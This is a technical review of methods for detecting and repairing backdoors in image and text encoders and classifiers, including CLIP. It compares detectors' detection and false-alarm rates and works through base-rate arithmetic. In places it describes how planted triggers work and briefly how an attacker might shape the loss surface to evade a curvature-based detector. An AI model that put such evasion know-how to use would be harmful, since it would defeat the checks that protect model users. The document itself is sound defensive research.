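BackdoorIDS still relies on concentrated embeddings, but among masked copies of one image instead of among different images. A trigger that doesn't dominate the embedding should be harder to detect this way, and the DRUPE results fit this. BackdoorIDS caught 523 of 632 triggered images. The trigger had changed the label of 90% of the caught images, but only 49% of the missed ones.

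In five tests, BackdoorIDS caught between 83% and 97% of triggered images and flagged between 17% and 28% of clean ones. In the DRUPE test, where 5% of the images had triggers, only about one in five of the 2,661 images it flagged was triggered. Classification accuracy fell from 75% to 56% if each rejected clean image is counted as an error. BackdoorIDS's developers report that different settings can greatly reduce the false alarms while still catching most triggered images.

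A buyer can expect BackdoorIDS, with its default settings, to raise many alarms on clean photographs for any encoder, so a handful of alarms would not be evidence of a backdoor.

### Comparing embeddings with those of trusted encoders

The Platonic Defense, from June 2026, is named after the hypothesis that large encoders come to represent images in compatible ways even when different teams train them separately. Chen and colleagues rely on that hypothesis to check whether a suspect embedding fits the embeddings that trusted encoders give the same image. Their main tests use DINOv2 and SigLIP2's image encoder as the trusted encoders.

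Encoders produce vectors of different lengths in unrelated coordinates, so a trained network first converts them to a common form. It then computes

score = α × (average cosine similarity between the suspect vector and each trusted vector) + β

where α and β are learned numbers. Training raises the score when all the embeddings come from one image and lowers it when the suspect embedding comes from a different image. If α is 10 and β is −5, an average similarity of 0.8 gives a score of 3, which the network treats as a 95% probability of a match. A similarity of 0.1 gives −4, or about 2%.

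Chen and colleagues also prove that, for an ideal score, the average gap between matching and mismatched embeddings is at least the mutual information between the suspect and trusted embeddings, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This guarantee doesn't directly cover backdoors, because the proof assumes that a mismatched embedding comes from another image chosen at random, while a backdoor produces a particular embedding that the attacker chose.

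A second network cleanses embeddings. During training, it receives a clean embedding with random noise added and uses the trusted embeddings to recover the original. After training, it replaces the suspect embedding with one that fits the trusted encoders, and the downstream classifier uses the replacement. The system can then classify a triggered image correctly instead of rejecting it.

Across the seven attacks on image-only encoders, this lowered the average success rate from 99.18% to 3.43%. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.6% to 66.49%, and accuracy on clean images rose slightly, to 77.47%. For the two attacks on CLIP, the success rate fell to zero. DeDe also reduced attack success, but it removed most of the accuracy on clean images. Chen and colleagues didn't include DECREE in these tests.

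A buyer could compare the suspect encoder with the trusted ones before deployment, but a backdoored encoder should also agree with them on clean images. The slight rise in clean accuracy suggests that the trusted encoders add useful information. A buyer who already has them might do better to use one of them instead.

The defence also depends on the trusted encoders being free of the same backdoor. Chen and colleagues tested this with four such encoders, some of them compromised. With one compromised, the attack failed in three of the four cases, but it succeeded 25.7% of the time when the compromised encoder was SigLIP2. With two compromised, the success rate ranged from 0% to 78.2%, depending on which two.

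## Was the recovered trigger planted?

A defender who scans an encoder before using it may recover a trigger that works and still not know whether an attacker put it there. Clean models also respond strongly to certain small changes in their input, and gradient descent is good at finding them.

### Why a search can succeed on a clean model

A linear classifier shows how this happens. Suppose it compares two classes by multiplying each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image, scaled to between 0 and 1, by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker changes every value by 4 brightness levels out of 255, always in the direction that favours the second class. If the weights have an average size of 0.05, the total shifts by 3,072 × 4/255 × 0.05, or about 2.4. This shift is the same for all images, so it changes the label of any image where the first class leads by less than 2.4. Random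 changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.04.

A single pattern, called a universal adversarial perturbation, can push the features of most images in the same direction, even though neural networks aren't linear. InverTune uses such a perturbation to guess the attacker's target.

A pattern can also make embeddings similar by shifting them all the same way. The embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. If a pattern shifts both by (10, 10), they become (11, 10) and (10, 11), with a similarity of 0.995. That would meet DECREE's threshold of 0.99 even if the encoder had no backdoor, so DECREE also has to consider the pattern's size.

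A trigger's size doesn't always show whether it was planted. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for natural backdoors in 56 downloaded models trained normally on clean data, and found at least one in every model. A natural backdoor is a fixed transformation that changes a model's answer on most inputs but not a person's. In an ImageNet classifier, a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, made the model assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to one class. The planted patch they show for comparison covers 4.6%.

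That comparison slightly exaggerates the problem, because an attacker chooses the size of a planted patch and a search might find a smaller one that works. But even without the comparison, the natural patch is small enough to look like a shortcut. Natural triggers can also be ordinary words. In one film-review classifier, inserting "tomatoes" could change the label of 90% of the test reviews.

Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data. Their detectors found 315 natural backdoors, while existing scanners, designed for planted ones, found at most 65. The scanners' detections would be false alarms for someone looking for tampering.

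These models were classifiers, so a pattern only had to change the label. Making embeddings nearly identical is a stricter requirement, which may be why DECREE flagged only two of 111 clean encoders.

### Success, resemblance and route

A recovered trigger can work even if it doesn't resemble the planted one or reaches the attacker's output through different internal features. A trigger that does resemble the planted one may still fail. A researcher who planted the backdoor can test whether the recovered trigger works, resembles the original, and acts through the same features, but a defender with a downloaded model can directly measure only whether it works.

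High success rates, such as those in *UNICORN*, don't show that the recovered triggers match the attacker's. Some of the triggers that Xu and colleagues tested were close to the planted ones but led to the wrong label.

A researcher can test whether the recovered and planted triggers work through the same mechanism inside the model by training the model to ignore the recovered trigger and then trying the planted one. Neural Cleanse's repairs suggest that they do, because the repairs disabled planted triggers even when the recovered ones differed in size and position.

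A defender with a trusted model can test the recovered trigger on it for indirect evidence of whether the trigger was planted. *What Do Deep Nets Learn?* (2021) reports that patterns learned from a normally trained classifier always worked on a backdoored one, but patterns learned from the backdoored classifier didn't work on the normal one. A recovered trigger that also works on the trusted model is therefore probably natural. If it fails there, that is weaker evidence that it was planted, because a natural pattern may also work on only one model. AMDET's anchor loss builds a similar comparison into the search.

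### Natural backdoors in CLIP

Wang and colleagues ran AMDET's search on OpenAI's official CLIP text encoder and recovered an input vector that behaves like a backdoor. When they put this vector into prompts, an image generator produced very similar pictures whatever the rest of the prompt described. They compare the vector to a universal adversarial perturbation.

The vector makes the tokens alike and moves the output away from normal, so AMDET's other two conditions can't reliably exclude it. Wang and colleagues therefore examine how the loss changes when they move the vector slightly. They choose two directions at right angles, one of them the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and calculate the loss at points on a grid around the solution. These values form a surface whose height is the loss.

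The curvature at each inner point of the grid is estimated from the loss at that point and its neighbours. If the loss is 3 one step to the left, 1 at the point and 3 one step to the right, the curvature in that direction is 3 − 2 × 1 + 3 = 4, and the point is at the bottom of a valley. For losses of 1, 3 and 1, the curvature is −4, and the point is on a ridge.

A surface can curve differently in different directions. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives that describes this, and for two directions it has four entries:

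H = [ ∂²L/∂x²  ∂²L/∂x∂y ; ∂²L/∂y∂x  ∂²L/∂y² ]

Its two eigenvalues are the largest and smallest curvature at that point. Both are positive in a bowl, and one is negative in a saddle. With 100 inner points there are 200 eigenvalues, and AMDET by default requires at least 160 (80%) to be positive.

Wang and colleagues varied this requirement in a test on CLIP. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures, assuming the test had equal numbers of clean and backdoored encoders.

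| Share of positive curvature required | Precision | Recall | Clean encoders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63.43% | 100% | about 58% |
| 70% | 68.96% | 100% | about 45% |
| 80% | 75.65% | 97.33% | about 31% |
| 90% | 78.41% | 90.11% | about 25% |

A stricter requirement reduces false alarms but eventually misses real backdoors. Wang and colleagues' text describes this trade-off backwards. Raising the requirement from 60% to 80% lowers recall only slightly and nearly halves the false alarms. Raising it from 80% to 90% misses about seven more backdoored encoders in every hundred and avoids about the same number of false alarms. Even at 90%, about a quarter of the clean encoders are flagged as backdoored, so curvature only partly separates the two groups.

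The false alarm rate at 80% is also much higher than the roughly 13% in the main CLIP tests, and Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

### Why a planted backdoor might form a bowl

Wang and colleagues argue that backdoor training explicitly optimises the trigger's effect, so the recovered vector should be at a minimum of the loss, where the surface curves upwards. In a clean encoder, the defender finds the vector only after training, so it may not be at a minimum, and the loss surface around it may slope and bend irregularly.

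This explanation is incomplete. The attacker adjusts the encoder's weights for a trigger made of real tokens, using the attacker's own loss. AMDET searches for a different vector by minimising a different loss, and it does this in both kinds of encoder. If the search converged fully, it would end at a minimum in either kind.

A slope alone wouldn't change the result either, because tilting a bowl moves its lowest point but leaves its curvature the same. A low share of positive eigenvalues must therefore come from irregular bending. Training might smooth the loss around a planted trigger for another reason, perhaps because it makes the encoder respond to the trigger in many different sentences, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

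The test also checks only two directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and a surface that curves upwards in those two may curve downwards in others. An attacker might exploit this by training the encoder to have a rougher loss near the backdoor. The adaptive attack that Wang and colleagues tested was meant to keep the tokens from becoming alike, and didn't target the curvature.

### How close the recovered vector comes

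AMDET's fidelity score measures how similar the recovered vector's output is to the real trigger's output. It was 83% to 88% on CLIP and LongCLIP, an angle of about 30 degrees between the two outputs, and about 50% on SigLIP, an angle of about 60 degrees. The recovered output therefore points roughly towards the attacker's target on CLIP, but only loosely on SigLIP.

Pictures from an image generator support the higher scores. In Wang and colleagues' examples, the recovered vector and the real trigger produced pictures of the same kind of subject. A defender could generate pictures from an unknown vector to get a hint of the attacker's target. However, CLIP's natural backdoor also produces a consistent picture, so a recognisable subject doesn't prove that the trigger was planted.

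The score measures only the output, so a vector could score 100% without resembling the trigger's wording or affecting the encoder's inner layers in the same way. A defender also can't calculate the score for a downloaded encoder, because the calculation requires the real trigger.

A verdict can be right even when fidelity is low. Every SigLIP encoder that AMDET flagged was backdoored, even though the recovered outputs were far from those of the planted triggers. Backdoor training had evidently changed these encoders in a way that the search could find without reproducing the trigger's exact effect.

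### Restricting the search with a diffusion model

AMDET filters out misleading solutions after finding them. In *DISTIL* (2025), Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues try to keep the search from reaching them. They argue that a search over all possible pixels easily ends in adversarial noise, which fools clean and backdoored classifiers alike. If the attacker used adversarial training, which makes a model more resistant to such noise, the recovered pattern might even work better on the clean model than on the backdoored one.

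DISTIL replaces the pixel search with a diffusion model that produces a picture in 50 steps. At each step, DISTIL nudges the picture in the direction that raises

log [ f(target | x) / f(source | x) ]

where f gives the suspect classifier's probability for each class. If the target has a probability of 0.2 and the source 0.4, the ratio is 0.5. Raising the target to 0.6 and lowering the source to 0.1 makes it 6. DISTIL also adds random noise at every step, to discourage patterns that work only when every pixel has exactly the right value.

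DISTIL adds the finished picture, which is the candidate trigger, to other images of the source class. It then computes a score by subtracting the average probability of the source class from that of the target class. It repeats this for different pairs of classes and uses the highest score to judge the classifier. The decision therefore depends on whether the pattern also works on new images.

On BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers, average accuracy was 88.5%. On six rounds of TrojAI it was 81.4%, though another scanner, K-Arm, did better in three of them. An experiment that removed parts of the method is more informative about adversarial noise. With clean images available, average accuracy over the six rounds was about 84% with the diffusion model and 66% when Mirzaei and colleagues optimised pixels directly. In the version that uses no clean images, leaving out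 the added noise lowered accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, so most of the benefit comes from restricting what the search can produce.

The restriction doesn't exclude every natural pattern. A generator meant to raise the probability of "truck" may draw part of a truck, and adding that part to other images could also influence a clean classifier. Mirzaei and colleagues expect the effect to be much stronger in a backdoored model, so they still need a threshold to separate backdoored models from clean ones.

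Mirzaei and colleagues built DISTIL for classifiers and adapted it to object detectors, both of which have class labels. An encoder has no class labels, so it has no target or source probability to put in the ratio. A defender could try guiding the diffusion model with the similarity between triggered embeddings instead, but they didn't test this.

### Several triggers for one backdoor

Even if a defender could recover the planted trigger exactly, other patterns might activate the same backdoor. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, made several working triggers for poisoned classifiers without knowing the original. They generated adversarial images for a smoothed version of the classifier, and a person then picked out colours from these images or cropped parts of them to use as triggers.

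Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) study the internal route directly in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They average a classifier's features over clean images and over images with the planted trigger, and define the backdoor direction as the direction from the clean average to the triggered one. For example, if the averages are (1, 1) and (4, 5), the difference is (3, 4), and dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8).

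Their attack changes an image to raise

−ℓ(f(x), target) + β · (features of x) · (backdoor direction)

The first term rewards the attacker's label, and the second rewards movement along the backdoor direction. In the example, an edit that moves an image's features from (2, 1) to (4, 4) raises the product from 2.0 to 5.6. On CIFAR-10 classifiers with four kinds of planted trigger, the attack succeeded on 92% to 100% of images when it could change each pixel by up to 32 brightness levels.

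The new patterns kept working after repairs that disabled the planted triggers. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, BAN lowered the planted triggers' success rate to 9–21%, but new patterns still worked on 74–87% of images. After NAD, a repair that trains the model to imitate a clean model's attention maps, the planted triggers worked on 8–10% of images and the new patterns on 63–85%. Training directly against the known trigger also left many new patterns effective.

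Abad and colleagues conclude that these repairs remove a trigger but leave the backdoor in place. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it, because their attack optimises a separate pattern for each image, and such patterns can often fool a clean classifier too. They show that the planted triggers fail on clean models, but they don't report how often the optimised attack succeeds there. Some of its success after repair may therefore reflect ordinary vulnerability to adversarial examples.

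Even if the recovered trigger moves features along the backdoor direction, it may not be the planted one. The planted trigger moves features towards the attacker's class, so almost any change that produces that label may move them partly in the same direction. A standard targeted attack without the second term also succeeded on 97% to 99% of CIFAR-10 images for three of the four backdoors, even with a limit of 8 levels. Comparing the backdoor direction with the direction towards genuine images of the target class would help distinguish the planted trigger from other changes that produce the same label.

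In another experiment, Abad and colleagues trained models to give images with the new patterns their correct labels, then ran the attack again. On CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time for three of the four backdoors. They take this as further evidence of a broad backdoor region, but the training was brief and used a separate pattern for each image, so it might have failed simply because the patterns have little in common.

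### What a detector needs and what a repair needs

Alternative triggers make detection easier, because a detector can correctly flag a model using any pattern that exposes the backdoor, not just the planted trigger. But clean models can have natural backdoors, so finding a pattern that works may not be evidence of tampering. A detector should therefore run the same search on comparable clean models and check whether the suspect model's result is unusual.

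How much the pattern's origin matters depends on the purpose of the scan. An investigator who wants to accuse a publisher of tampering has to rule out natural explanations. For a user deciding whether a system is safe, a small patch that changes 94% of labels is a problem whether or not someone planted it. Tao and colleagues argue that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones. Their argument is stronger for patches and words than for CLIP's natural vector, because nobody has shown that a user can type text with the same effect as the vector. It also doesn't help someone choose between models if all of them have natural backdoors, and additional training may then be more useful than a verdict on each model. Tao and colleagues report that such training removed the vulnerabilities they studied and reduced accuracy by less than 2%.

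Correctly detecting that a model is backdoored is not enough to repair it. If a defender recovers a natural trigger instead of the planted one and trains the model against it, the planted backdoor may survive. In the tests on CLIP models, planted triggers still worked about half the time after repairs that used a trigger for the wrong class or a universal perturbation.

One recovered trigger may not be enough to remove a backdoor, even when it leads to the right class. Xu and colleagues' repair alternates between recovering triggers and retraining the model. After one round, a planted patch still worked on 21.5% of images, compared with 1.4% after repeated rounds. Testing only the trigger used for the repair can't reveal others that still activate the backdoor, so a defender should search the repaired model again from new starting points and compare the result with the same search on a clean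 model.

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, where the defender can retrain on correct labels. For an encoder, one option is to train it to give each triggered image the same embedding as its clean original. Xu and colleagues' repair loss includes such a term for a classifier's features, but they combined it with labels and didn't test whether it can remove a backdoor by itself.

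## How reliability compares with supervised detectors

Running a search on clean models also measures a scanner's false alarm rate, which a buyer needs to know how seriously to take an alarm. The table lists detectors that compute a trigger, mostly with the rates their designers report. The first five rows are supervised methods for classifiers. The table omits BTI-DBF and InverTune because they repair models that a defender already suspects.

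| Method | What it varies | What it measures | What the defender needs | Models tested | Attacks | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Pixels | Trigger size for each label | Labelled images | 6 backdoored classifiers and clean counterparts | Fixed patterns | 6 of 6 | None |
| ABS | One neuron, then pixels | Score of each label | Labelled images | 177 backdoored, 144 clean | Several kinds | Over 90% in most settings | None in FeatureRE's tests |
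| FeatureRE | An editing network and a feature mask | Label, and agreement between features | Ten images per class | 80 backdoored, 80 clean | Patch, filter, warp, generated trigger | 75 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| UNICORN | A recoding of the image | Label, features and visible change | Clean images | 20 backdoored, 20 clean | Colour filter | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DISTIL | Pictures from a diffusion model | Gap between class probabilities | Class labels and a diffusion model | BackdoorBench and TrojAI | Those in the two collections | Accuracy of 88.5% and 81.4% | Counted in the accuracy |
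| DECREE | Pixels | Similarity between embeddings | Unlabelled images and a fixed size limit | 333 backdoored, 111 clean encoders | Strong, fixed patches | 330 of 333 | 2 of 111 |
| SSL-Cleanse | Pixels | Trigger size for each cluster | Unlabelled images like the target | 600 backdoored, 600 clean encoders | SSL-Backdoor, CTRL | 450 of 600 | 74 of 600 |
| CLIP-Inspector | Pixels, within a limit | Margin for each class name | The whole classifier and its class names | 40 backdoored, 10 clean | BadCLIP, Blended, WaNet, SIBA | 38 of 40 | 1 of 10 |
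| LMSanitator | Seven input vectors | Outputs for different sentences | Sentences, and thresholds for each architecture | 480 backdoored, 480 clean encoders | Four attacks with trigger words | 440 of 480 | 29 of 480 |
| AMDET | One input vector | Similarity between tokens | Prompts and a trusted related encoder | 1,800 backdoored, 1,800 clean encoders | Words and phrases | 89% | About 9% |

The SSL-Cleanse counts are totals of Zheng and colleagues' results across two datasets, two attacks and three training methods. On CIFAR-10, SSL-Cleanse detected 211 of 300 backdoored encoders and flagged 28 of 300 clean ones. On ImageNet-100, it detected 239 backdoored encoders and flagged 46 clean ones. AMDET's false-alarm rate is calculated on the assumption that each of its six settings had the same number of clean encoders.

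### Why the rows do not form a ranking

DECREE has the best pair of rates among the encoder scanners, but it was tested on much stronger backdoors than SSL-Cleanse was. Running each detector on the other's encoders might narrow or reverse the gap.

Attack strength doesn't explain all of the variation in detection. CTRL succeeded on 60% to 82% of images with CIFAR-10 and only 36% to 45% with ImageNet-100, yet SSL-Cleanse detected 112 of 150 CTRL encoders on CIFAR-10 and 131 of 150 on ImageNet-100. Something about the dataset or its clusters evidently mattered more than how well the trigger worked.

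The same attack can also vary in strength between studies. BadEncoder had to reach a 99% success rate in Feng and colleagues' tests, but it succeeded 84.1% of the time in Chen and colleagues' tests of *DEFUSE*.

Accuracy figures are even harder to compare because the test sets contain different shares of clean models. A detector that flagged every model as backdoored would score 50% on Zheng and colleagues' encoders, 75% on Feng and colleagues' and 80% on Jindal and colleagues' models. SSL-Cleanse caught 80% of the backdoored encoders on ImageNet-100, and the 82.2% "average detection success rate" in its summary is accuracy. CLIP-Inspector's 94% is also accuracy, measured on all 50 models including the clean ones, although Jindal and colleagues conclude that it detects 94% of backdoored models.

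Small test sets make these results noisy. Zheng and colleagues report two SSL-Cleanse results for the CTRL attack on CIFAR-10 with BYOL training. The detector raised false alarms on 4 of 50 clean encoders in the main results and 8 of 50 in an experiment on the amount of data, so a false-alarm rate taken from either result alone could be off by a factor of two.

### Supervised inversion on other people's models

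Public collections of backdoored classifiers remove one source of bias, because the team that designs a detector doesn't also build its test models. Detectors score lower on these collections than in most original papers. DISTIL scored 81.4% on TrojAI, close to SSL-Cleanse's overall accuracy of 81.3%, but the models and tasks differ too much to conclude that the methods are equally good. K-Arm beat DISTIL in three of the six TrojAI rounds. Mirzaei and colleagues, who designed DISTIL, ran this comparison, so it is only partly independent.

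Most failures in later tests involve triggers that don't fit the scanner's assumptions. In FeatureRE's tests, ABS did much worse on generated triggers than on patches. In BTI-DBF's tests, FeatureRE did badly on warps and generated triggers.

Jindal and colleagues found the same effect in CLIP classifiers. They planted each attack in ten models and counted how often each scanner identified the target class.

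| Attack | Average success of the planted trigger | CLIP-Inspector | Pixel | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 98% | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Blended | 99.7% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| SIBA | 66% | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| WaNet | 93% | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Neural Cleanse missed all ten SIBA models, which is surprising because SIBA's trigger changes only about 3% of the pixels and should suit scanners that look for small triggers. A possible explanation is that the trigger is also faint, and a search that penalizes area but not strength does not favor faint patterns. The recovered triggers fit this explanation. On the SSIM scale, where 1 means that two images look identical, BadCLIP's planted trigger scores 0.96 and CLIP-Inspector's recovered triggers average 0.93. Neural Cleanse's average 0.76 and Pixel's 0.63, so both found much more visible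 patterns, and strong visible patterns can also push images into harmless classes.

CLIP-Inspector uses the same limit on pixel changes as BadCLIP's trigger. This may have helped it against BadCLIP, but not against Blended, whose trigger is much stronger. An attack with a large, opaque patch that works only at full strength would be a fairer test of CLIP-Inspector's assumption.

### Both kinds of scan on the same encoders

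Feng and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. On ten backdoored encoders, DECREE and ABS each found all ten, and Neural Cleanse found nine. These results are weak evidence of which is better. A scanner that detects 90% of such backdoors would find all ten about a third of the time, and one that detects 74% would do so about 5% of the time.

The supervised scanners also had an advantage because they were run on classifiers that included the attack's target class. Feng and colleagues report no results for clean encoders in this comparison, so it gives no false-alarm rates. It does show that DECREE can match supervised scanners on strong patch backdoors even when those scanners have this advantage.

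Zheng and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and ABS on classifiers built from encoders with weaker attacks, but they don't give SSL-Cleanse's result for those encoders. Its average rates can't substitute for that result, because the supervised scanners may have been tested on unusually easy or difficult examples.

The re-test of DECREE in *DEFUSE* can't fill the gap either, because Chen and colleagues scored individual images instead of encoders. For example, DECREE detected 57% of images with the CTRL trigger, although it had classified an encoder backdoored with CTRL as clean in Feng and colleagues' tests.

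A useful comparison would use one pool of clean and backdoored encoders, covering strong and weak attacks and both patch and pervasive triggers. Each supervised scanner would run on two classifiers per encoder, one with a class for the attack target and one without. The researchers would then compare detection rates at the same false-alarm rate. Computing time shouldn't prevent this. At Feng and colleagues' figure of about 65 minutes per classifier, scanning one classifier for each of 444 small encoders would take about 20 days on a single machine.

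### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

All the test sets above contain far more backdoored models than a buyer is likely to meet. Let π be the share of encoders that have a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are correct is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose 1 encoder in 100 has a backdoor, and a website scans 10,000 encoders with DECREE. At a detection rate of 330/333, DECREE flags about 99 of the 100 backdoored encoders. At a false positive rate of 2/111, it also flags about 178 of the 9,900 clean ones. So 99 of the 277 alarms, or 36%, are correct. With SSL-Cleanse's rates on ImageNet-100, 5% would be correct.

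The answer depends heavily on the assumed share of one in 100. The table repeats the calculation for other shares and detectors.

| Detector | 1 in 10 backdoored | 1 in 100 backdoored | 1 in 1,000 backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | 86% | 36% | 5% |
| UNICORN, colour filter | 69% | 17% | 2% |
| LMSanitator | 63% | 13% | 1.5% |
| CLIP-Inspector | 51% | 9% | 0.9% |
| SSL-Cleanse, ImageNet-100 | 37% | 5% | 0.5% |

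False alarms are also a problem for detectors that use labels. UNICORN flagged one of 20 clean classifiers, and at that rate most of its alarms would be wrong when backdoors are rare.

These percentages are uncertain. DECREE's two false alarms in 111 encoders are compatible with a true false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 6.4% (the exact 95% interval). If 1 in 100 encoders were backdoored, that would make between 14% and 82% of its alarms correct. For ResNet18 alone, where the false-alarm rate was 2 in 30, about 13% would be correct. SSL-Cleanse's estimate is more precise because it rests on 300 clean encoders, and roughly 4% to 7% of its alarms would be correct.

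The interval assumes that the clean encoders are independent. Feng and colleagues started from a single published CLIP encoder, so their 24 clean CLIP tests probably provide less evidence about other CLIP-style encoders than tests of 24 separately trained ones would.

If 1 in 100 encoders is backdoored, a detector as sensitive as DECREE would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.11% for 90% of its alarms to be correct. When a detector raises no false alarms on n clean encoders, the upper 95% confidence limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is at most 0.11% would take about 2,700 clean encoders with no false alarms.

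A low false-alarm rate can matter more than a high detection rate when few encoders are backdoored. In Wang and colleagues' tests, AMDET caught fewer backdoors on SigLIP than on CLIP but raised no false alarms on SigLIP. If the SigLIP test included 600 clean encoders, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.5%. In that case, if 1 in 100 encoders were backdoored, at least 61% of alarms would be correct. On CLIP, where AMDET flagged about 13% of the clean encoders, between 6% and 7% of alarms would be correct at the same backdoor rate.

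A buyer can still act on an alarm that is probably false, for instance by running another scan. If the second scan detects 90% of backdoors and flags 10% of clean encoders, an alarm from both it and DECREE would raise the chance of a backdoor from 36% to about 83%. This assumes the two scanners make unrelated mistakes, but a natural backdoor could easily set off both.

Passing a DECREE scan is also less reassuring than its detection rate suggests. If real backdoors are like those in DECREE's tests, a pass lowers the chance that an encoder has a backdoor from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,800. If a quarter of real backdoors are kinds DECREE never flags, the chance falls only to about 1 in 380.

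### Comparing labels and comparing encoders

A supervised scan such as Neural Cleanse compares mask sizes across the labels of one model. If a change in training made every label easier to reach and halved all the mask sizes, their median and deviation would also halve, and the anomaly index would stay the same. DECREE finds one trigger per encoder and compares its size with a limit that applies to all encoders. A similar change could therefore cause a false alarm by lowering a clean encoder's trigger size from 0.15 to 0.075.

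Image size, architecture, training data and training method can therefore affect DECREE's results even when the encoder is clean. Dividing the trigger's size by that of the largest possible input puts small and large images on one scale, but clean encoders may still get different values. Feng and colleagues' results show a slight effect. DECREE found a smaller trigger for a random backdoored encoder than for a random clean one 99.8% of the time across all 444 encoders, 99.9% of the time within CIFAR-10, and always within ImageNet and within CLIP.

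SSL-Cleanse also compares triggers within one encoder, using clusters in place of labels. Its average accuracy was similar across training methods, at 81.75% with BYOL, 82% with SimCLR and 80.25% with MoCo V2, another contrastive method. This fits the idea that comparing triggers within one encoder protects the detector from differences in training.

Comparing trigger sizes within a model creates a different problem, because every label or cluster is another chance for a false alarm. If a clean model's trigger sizes were normally distributed, the smallest would lie more than two standard deviations below the average about 21% of the time with 10 labels or clusters, and about 90% of the time with 100. SSL-Cleanse raised far fewer false alarms than this, so its trigger sizes evidently aren't normally distributed, but it did raise more on ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR-10.

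Detection accuracy also depends on choosing the right number of clusters. Zheng and colleagues report that using 100 clusters for ImageNet-100 instead of 20 improved accuracy by 30%, to 80%. If they mean percentage points, accuracy with 20 clusters was 50%, no better than guessing. Supervised detectors avoid this problem because the labels already set the number of classes.

Reliability also depends on the amount of data. When Zheng and colleagues raised the number of images from 5% to 10% of the training set's size, the number of CTRL encoders SSL-Cleanse detected rose from 28 to 38 out of 50 on CIFAR-10, and from 38 to 43 on ImageNet-100. The triggers CLIP-Inspector recovered were 50% to 60% less successful with 100 images than with 1,000. DECREE needed only 50 images, perhaps because it doesn't have to group images into clusters and the backdoors in its tests were strong.

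The source of the clean models is a bigger concern for AMDET. Wang and colleagues made all of theirs by fine-tuning official encoders on captions from COCO, a standard photo dataset. AMDET looks for a vector that gives different outputs in the suspect and trusted encoders. A clean encoder adapted to medical reports or another language would differ from the original on many more inputs, and might set off more false alarms.

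### Setting a threshold

The safest way to set DECREE's limit for a new kind of encoder is to scan clean encoders of the same kind. A clean suspect has a 1/(m + 1) chance of having a smaller trigger than all m comparable clean encoders. That chance is 7.7% with 12 clean encoders and 1% with 99. Reaching the 0.11% needed in the earlier example would take about 900. Feng and colleagues report 48 hours to train a backdoored encoder. If a clean one took as long, training even 99 would take more than six months on one machine. Downloading existing encoders is faster, but few share the same architecture and training, and some might have backdoors.

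Supervised and label-based scanners also benefit from calibration. Jindal and colleagues suggest replacing CLIP-Inspector's fixed threshold of 2 when a small set of known clean and backdoored models is available. They would reuse the new threshold only for scans with the same number of classes and images.

They recommend choosing the detection threshold by Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. This is a poor choice when backdoors are rare, because J gives a one-point rise in detection the same weight as a one-point fall in false alarms. Suppose one threshold detects 95% of backdoors with 5% false alarms, and another detects 80% with 0.5%. J is 0.90 for the first and 0.795 for the second, so the rule picks the first. If 1 in 100 encoders has a backdoor, only 16% of the first threshold's alarms would be correct, compared with 62% of the second's.

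Detectors that check individual images have the same difficulty. In *DEFUSE*, the best threshold varied with the dataset. Chen and colleagues found that a linear fit to the average similarity between images and their reconstructions explained 67% of this variation. A defender could use the fit to estimate a threshold for new data, but it leaves a third of the variation unexplained.

Theory can't yet replace these measurements. For the Platonic Defense, Chen and colleagues propose a threshold halfway between the average scores of matching and mismatched embeddings, and prove that the chance of each kind of error is at most

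exp(−γ² / 8κ²)

Here γ is the distance between the two averages and κ is a limit on how widely the scores spread. When γ is eight times κ, the bound is about 0.03%. Chen and colleagues note that scores confined to a fixed range always meet the condition, with κ equal to half the range. But γ can't exceed the full range, which is 2κ, so with this choice of κ the bound is never below exp(−1/2), or about 61%. A defender therefore has to measure the spread to get a useful guarantee.

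### Larger encoders

The image encoders in Feng and colleagues' tests were all ResNets, with 11 million to 38 million parameters. The main evidence on larger vision transformers comes from Liu and Zhang, who found that DECREE flagged backdoored versions of CLIP and EVA. Those results don't measure how often it flags clean models by mistake. Estimating that rate for large transformers would require testing many clean ones. Jin and colleagues' test raised no alarms on ten clean models, but even that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 26%.

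Jindal and colleagues' 50 models all use ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that divides an image into 16-by-16-pixel squares. Their results show that pixel inversion can work through a transformer when class names are available. The results are weaker evidence about backdoors in the transformer itself, which the team tested on only three extra models.

Encoder size could affect the search as well as the threshold. LMSanitator missed far more backdoors on RoBERTa-large than on the smaller RoBERTa-base. Similarly, a pixel search that stops too early would return too large a trigger, and the detector would classify a backdoored encoder as clean.

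DECREE's limit also allows for large patches when the images are large. 10% of the maximum corresponds to a solid patch of 10 × 10 pixels on a 32 × 32 image, but 70 × 70 pixels on a 224 × 224 image. A clean encoder would pass only if no pattern that small could make its embeddings of different images similar. This needs testing on each new kind of encoder, because natural patches of about 22 × 22 pixels can change an ImageNet classifier's labels.
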